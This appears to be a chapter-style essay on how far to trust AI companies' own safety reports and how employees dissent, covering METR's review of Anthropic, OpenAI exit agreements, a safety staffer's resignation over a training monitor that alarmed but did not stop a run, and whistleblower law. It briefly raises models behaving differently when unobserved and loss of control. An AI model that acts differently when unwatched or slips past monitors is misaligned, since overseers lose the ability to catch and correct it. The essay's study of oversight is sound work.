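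In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this convenient indicator as very loose evidence. Research may not speed up by as much, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may produce nothing useful.

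### What outside review can repair

METR's staff lose nothing if Anthropic delays a model, so they had a reason to recalculate a figure that Anthropic had reason to round down. Outside review mainly corrects for this kind of incentive. The review also put the disagreement on the public record, where Anthropic's investors and critics could see it.

METR still depended on Anthropic for nearly all of its evidence. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't run its own tests on them, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. METR said Anthropic was generous and gave more than expected. But in 2025 METR acknowledged that its review practices at the time would not be reliable if a developer tried to manipulate them, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did.

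Readers depended on Anthropic even more. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but he defended them for the same reason and because the details were commercially sensitive.

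This defense has some merit. If faster AI research is dangerous, a report that taught everyone how to do it would be a poor safety measure. But protecting trade secrets and protecting the public call for the same redactions here, so an outsider can't tell which was the reason for a given one. Showing the evidence in confidence to someone with public authority would protect the public just as well. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the evidence.

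The terms of METR's reviews have varied a good deal. When METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could edit the draft before METR approved the final text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing from it. In November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. These terms were better, but this was the heavily redacted review, because METR had seen far more by then and Anthropic had more to remove.

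In Wildavsky's terms, METR has earned some trust but has little power. It can embarrass Anthropic, but it can't order the company to revise a report or hold back a model. Most of the employees who know what was redacted can't either, including any who object to the company's assessments.

### Reading a company's safety report

These cases suggest some checks for an analyst who has to decide how far to believe a company's account of its own risks:

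1. Find the decision that the report feeds into. Which result would have led the company to delay or withdraw a model, and who had the authority to do it? If no result would have, the report may be serving the purpose that PERT served for Polaris.
2. For each headline number, look for another that would suffer if the company pursued only the first. For flaws found, that could be flaws fixed, or the hours that maintainers spend on false reports.
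3. Turn verbal claims back into numbers. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97 and equally true of 1.1.
4. Compare the thresholds with those in the previous report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy. Companies can have good reasons for such changes, but an analyst should check the models against the old threshold as well.
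5. Read the outside reviewer's terms before the reviewer's conclusions. Look for who chose the evidence, who could edit or veto the text, and whether the reviewer could test the models directly.
6. Look for mistakes that the company found in its own work. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses, which it had previously missed. An admission like that is embarrassing to publish, so it is better evidence of self-evaluation than another rating of "low".

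## When insiders disagree with their leaders

A company's employees see more than outside reviewers such as METR, who see what the company agrees to show them. Some employees object to what the company does. People praise almost any such objection as "speaking truth to power", but the phrase covers three different acts.

Wildavsky's book is about candid advice, in which an analyst privately tells a client something unwelcome and the client remains free to ignore it. Employees make an organized internal objection when they put a disagreement on record, for example in a petition or a formal complaint, and ask leaders to answer it. An insider makes a public disclosure by taking the matter outside the organization, hoping that others will force a change. Public disclosure usually destroys the client's trust, which an adviser depends on, so someone who is good at one of these acts may be bad at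 another.

Radin thought the picture of one person talking to one ruler no longer fit even advisers. She described the staff of a federal policy office who told their new boss that their role was to advise the Secretary, though none of them had ever had direct contact with the Secretary. By the 1990s analysts worked throughout government and in think tanks and companies, and often spent their time arguing with other analysts. She suggested "speaking truths to multiple powers" as a more accurate description.

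An AI company's employees also face several powers. A manager can fix a faulty test, but it takes a board to remove a chief executive and a legislature to change the law. For Wildavsky, a difficulty is a problem only if some organization can solve it, so a dissenter who appeals to one that can't may only have described a difficulty.

### Voice, exit and disloyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organization can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit shows managers that something is wrong but not what. Voice gives them more information, but it takes effort and risks retaliation.

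Exit can also weaken voice. When Nigeria's state railway deteriorated, the customers who cared most about service moved their goods to trucks, and the railway lost the people most likely to complain. An AI company whose most worried employees resign may hear fewer objections. But managers can easily ignore a complaint from someone who would never leave, so voice often depends on the threat of exit.

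A leader can weaken a dissenter by making dissent part of the job. Hirschman's example comes from the Vietnam War, when, as the former official James Thomson had heard, President Lyndon Johnson greeted his aide Bill Moyers at meetings with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". In City Ethics' summary, an official dissenter agrees to keep the process secret and so gives up the strongest weapon, the threat to resign and say why.

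David Weimer and Aidan Vining applied Hirschman's terms to policy analysts in their textbook *Policy Analysis: Concepts and Practice* (1989). Analysts have duties to the client, to the integrity of the analysis and to their own idea of a good society, and these can conflict. Weimer and Vining add disloyalty, which means acting against the client's wishes, and combine it with voice and exit to get seven responses, each with drawbacks.

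| Response | Made up of | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protest inside the organization | Voice | The client may stop listening or punish the analyst |
| Resign | Exit | The analyst loses all influence, and the client may never learn why |
| Issue an ultimatum | Voice and exit | It fails if the client can do without the analyst |
| Leak | Voice and disloyalty | It breaks a promise, and colleagues fall under suspicion |
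| Resign and disclose | Exit and disloyalty | The analyst loses access and may face legal action |
| Sabotage the policy | Disloyalty | It deceives the client and avoids any debate |
| Speak out until silenced | All three | It usually ends in dismissal |

Weimer and Vining think that an analyst whose client misrepresents the analysis has to do more than refuse to help. How much more may depend on the cost of leaving. Milan's *Regarding ‘exit’* reprints a 1982 passage in which Hank Jenkins-Smith suggests that an analyst devoted to a cause may have an ethical duty to keep "one's bags packed", provided that leaving is not too expensive. Leaving was very expensive for some OpenAI employees.

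### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Employees who agreed to give up voice could thus exit without risking that equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign the agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox that month and then published company documents that supported her story. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to equity and was embarrassed by it, although he had signed incorporation papers that gave the company wide power over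 former employees' shares. Within about a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the ban on criticism.

The dissent worked quickly because it came with a solution. Anyone could read the clause, and OpenAI could drop it by sending some letters. Bad publicity gave the company a reason to send them.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They claimed that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had little obligation to share it, and that confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism about risk, support open criticism, and give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body. They also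 asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

The signatories had good evidence about the agreements but offered no new facts about the danger of any particular model. Their duty of confidentiality would have made such facts hard to share. Companies could have carried out most of the signatories' requests, and California later required large developers to provide anonymous reporting. But Kokotajlo left because he doubted that OpenAI could handle advanced AI responsibly, and neither the reporting rules nor the end of the exit agreements resolves that doubt.

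### A resignation in October 2026

David Robinson resigned over that larger question. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, and led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. On October 3, 2026, he explained in The Atlantic why he had quit. He claimed that OpenAI relies on trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He thought the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

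His main evidence was the Hugging Face attack and what followed. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the attack, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut it down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns.

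Robinson wanted AI companies to borrow methods from such industries, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He also wanted them to wait to build much stronger systems until they had developed the science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. He thought the pressure to do this would have to come from outside the companies.

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by saying it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. In the same week, the company shelved the launch of a model called Astra, which had failed its own safety tests. Nobody has shown that Robinson had anything to do with this decision. The decision is slight evidence against his criticism, since a company that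 always put the launch first would have released the model.

"Run AI companies like nuclear plants" is too vague to be a program. But Robinson's evidence contains a problem that OpenAI could solve by making the alarm stop the run automatically and accepting that false alarms would waste some computing time. The request for new science is harder to judge. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a model behaves well unobserved, so that is still a difficulty. A company could stop building stronger models until somebody learns how, but it would fall behind any rival that continued.

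Some of Robinson's critics questioned his motives. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) describes online commenters who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much equity they held and sold. The request is reasonable, but Robinson's wealth doesn't make his account of a two-and-a-half-hour delay any harder to check. It may only explain why he could afford to give that account.

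Robinson could also cite Paul Christiano, who has more power than Robinson had. Christiano used to lead OpenAI's alignment research and had left the company years before he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on September 9. He also took a seat on the committee with the final say over safety decisions. According to 新智元, he wrote on joining that AI's rapid progress brings a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

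### A cable from Kabul

The best-known formal route for objections inside the US government is the State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats use it to send policy objections to the department's leaders. The policy planning staff must reply, and the rules forbid reprisals. One of its best-documented uses, which did not concern AI, includes the kind of specific request that Robinson's essay mostly lacks.

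On July 13, 2021, 23 embassy staff in Kabul warned Secretary of State Antony Blinken in a cable that the Taliban were gaining ground fast and that Afghan forces could collapse. They asked the department to begin evacuation flights by August 1 and to register eligible Afghans in advance. The White House announced flights the next day, although officials said the planning was already under way. By the time Kabul fell on August 15, the flights had taken out only about 2,000 people. Blinken later told Congress that he had read the cable and replied to it, and that the staff had not predicted a collapse before American troops left.

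The diplomats were right about the danger, and they had proposed action the department could take. But President Joe Biden also had to consider the Afghan government, which had discouraged a mass evacuation because it feared a crisis of confidence. The diplomats' plan might have saved more people or made the collapse come sooner.

When a House committee subpoenaed the cable in 2023, the department resisted, arguing that future dissenters would keep quiet if they expected Congress to read their messages. It eventually let committee leaders see a version without the names. The dispute shows why an organization can't simply make internal objections public, since many people will object only in private.

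POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog group's review of dissent channels across the US government, found few public cases in which a channel had changed a policy. Some employees feared or reported reprisals, while others said they had suffered none. Most channels only make sure that leaders hear the objection, but some agencies that deal mainly with technical disputes also have someone investigate and reach a conclusion. An AI company could do the same for questions such as whether a safety test was valid.

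### After the argument is lost

In January 2017, about a thousand diplomats signed a dissent against President Donald Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. His press secretary, Sean Spicer, said they should "get with the program or they can go".

That was a crude statement of a serious principle. Officials have a duty to carry out lawful decisions even after losing the argument, because voters chose the people who decide. The Illinois State Bar Association (2017) points out that civil servants rarely make the final decision about policy. O'Leary's *The New Guerrilla Government* uses the term "guerrilla government" for public servants who work against their superiors' wishes. When the policy is lawful, these public servants overrule the voters, often without the voters' knowledge.

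An official who can't in good conscience carry out a lawful decision can resign. Hall Hall's job at the British embassy in Washington was to explain Brexit to Americans. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2021), she describes leaving as an immensely painful end to 33 years as a diplomat. A single resignation rarely changes much. Clark (2022) counts more than a hundred principled resignations from the first Trump administration and finds that resignation is most powerful when a group of senior officials threatens it together. In January 2021 the leaders of the Justice Department threatened to resign together to stop Trump from replacing the acting attorney general with an official who would help him contest the election, and Trump backed down.

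OpenAI's employees have also threatened to quit in support of their leader, and in larger numbers than safety dissenters have ever had. After the board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees said they would leave unless he came back, and he returned within a week.

Employees of an AI company have no democratic reason to defer to a chief executive whom nobody elected. But their contracts and duties of confidentiality bind them whether or not the company is behaving well.

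### A briefer's case against the phrase

In *A Former Presidential Briefer Rethinks Truth to Power*, Beth Sanner argues that people should stop urging intelligence officers to speak truth to power. She briefed Trump in the Oval Office more than a hundred times and says she never thought of herself as doing so. "Truth" suggests something indisputable, but leaders usually most need to know what an adversary intends, which analysts can only estimate. While Russian troops were massing near Ukraine, she wrote that their number was a fact but Vladimir Putin's purpose was not.

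Sanner also thinks the phrase makes analysts worse at their work. People who believe they own the truth are slow to change their minds, and she thinks this contributed to the false judgment in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Leaders who disagree with such an analyst will feel accused of dishonesty and may stop listening. She would rather officers "call it like they see it" and state how confident they are. Leaders can act without certainty, as President Barack Obama did when he approved the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound on evidence he called a 50/50 proposition.

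Her advice suits disputes over AI, where the important claims are mostly estimates. But careful wording won't protect an analyst from a leader who dislikes the estimate. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, fired the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, weeks after the council had contradicted the administration's claims about ties between Venezuela's government and a criminal gang. Gabbard's office said it was removing politics from intelligence. An essay in Lawfare describes the firing as part of a plan. It says that analysts who speak up may suffer the consequences alone, even though their silence would harm the whole country.

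### What the law protects

For decades, federal law has protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Private employees have no general equivalent. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, they are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking any law.

SB 53 partly fills this gap in California. It protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal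 reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is eligible for its protections. An engineer outside the safety team who sees a serious danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 also does not protect anyone for telling a newspaper.

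European Union law protects more people, including contractors and former employees, but only for reporting breaches of law. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive applies from August 2, 2026 to reports of violations of the Act. The directive also protects a person who goes public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if the person has good reason to think the public is in imminent danger.

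Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with nearly the same provisions, which would also protect contractors. Congress had not enacted these provisions by August 20, when Sayidali and colleagues, who favor the bill, called for stronger ones.

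Even under a strong law, employees can struggle to prove that they were fired for objecting. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may conclude that objecting is dangerous even if OpenAI is telling the truth.

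### When the dissenter is wrong

The best argument for dissent is that leaders learn about their organization from people who have reasons to soften bad news. Kokotajlo and Piper made the threat to equity public, and if Altman really did not know about it, they also told him something his own managers had not.

But an insider can be sincere and close to the evidence and still be wrong. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told his managers and then the Washington Post that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Google said its reviewers had found no evidence for this and fired him for breaking confidentiality rules. Most AI researchers thought he had mistaken fluent text for inner experience. An insider may also lack information that others in the company have. For example, a researcher who finds an alarming test result may not know that another team has already fixed the fault.

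Disclosure can also harm the colleagues who stay. Shortly before Robinson published his essay, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. It said they had handled sensitive information outside its established procedures and broken the trust its work depends on. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, agreed that safety researchers should not be completely free to reveal technical secrets. According to 爱范儿, he also thought the case depended on what kind of information they had mishandled, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

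If the three exposed trade secrets for no good reason, OpenAI may respond by showing test results to fewer people, who will then catch fewer errors. If they were trying to expose a danger, the dismissals will make their colleagues more afraid to ask questions, and they too will catch fewer errors. OpenAI could reduce both risks by letting someone with the power to delay a launch investigate technical objections and report back to the people who made them. Employees who get a serious answer to their objections have less reason to take them outside the company.
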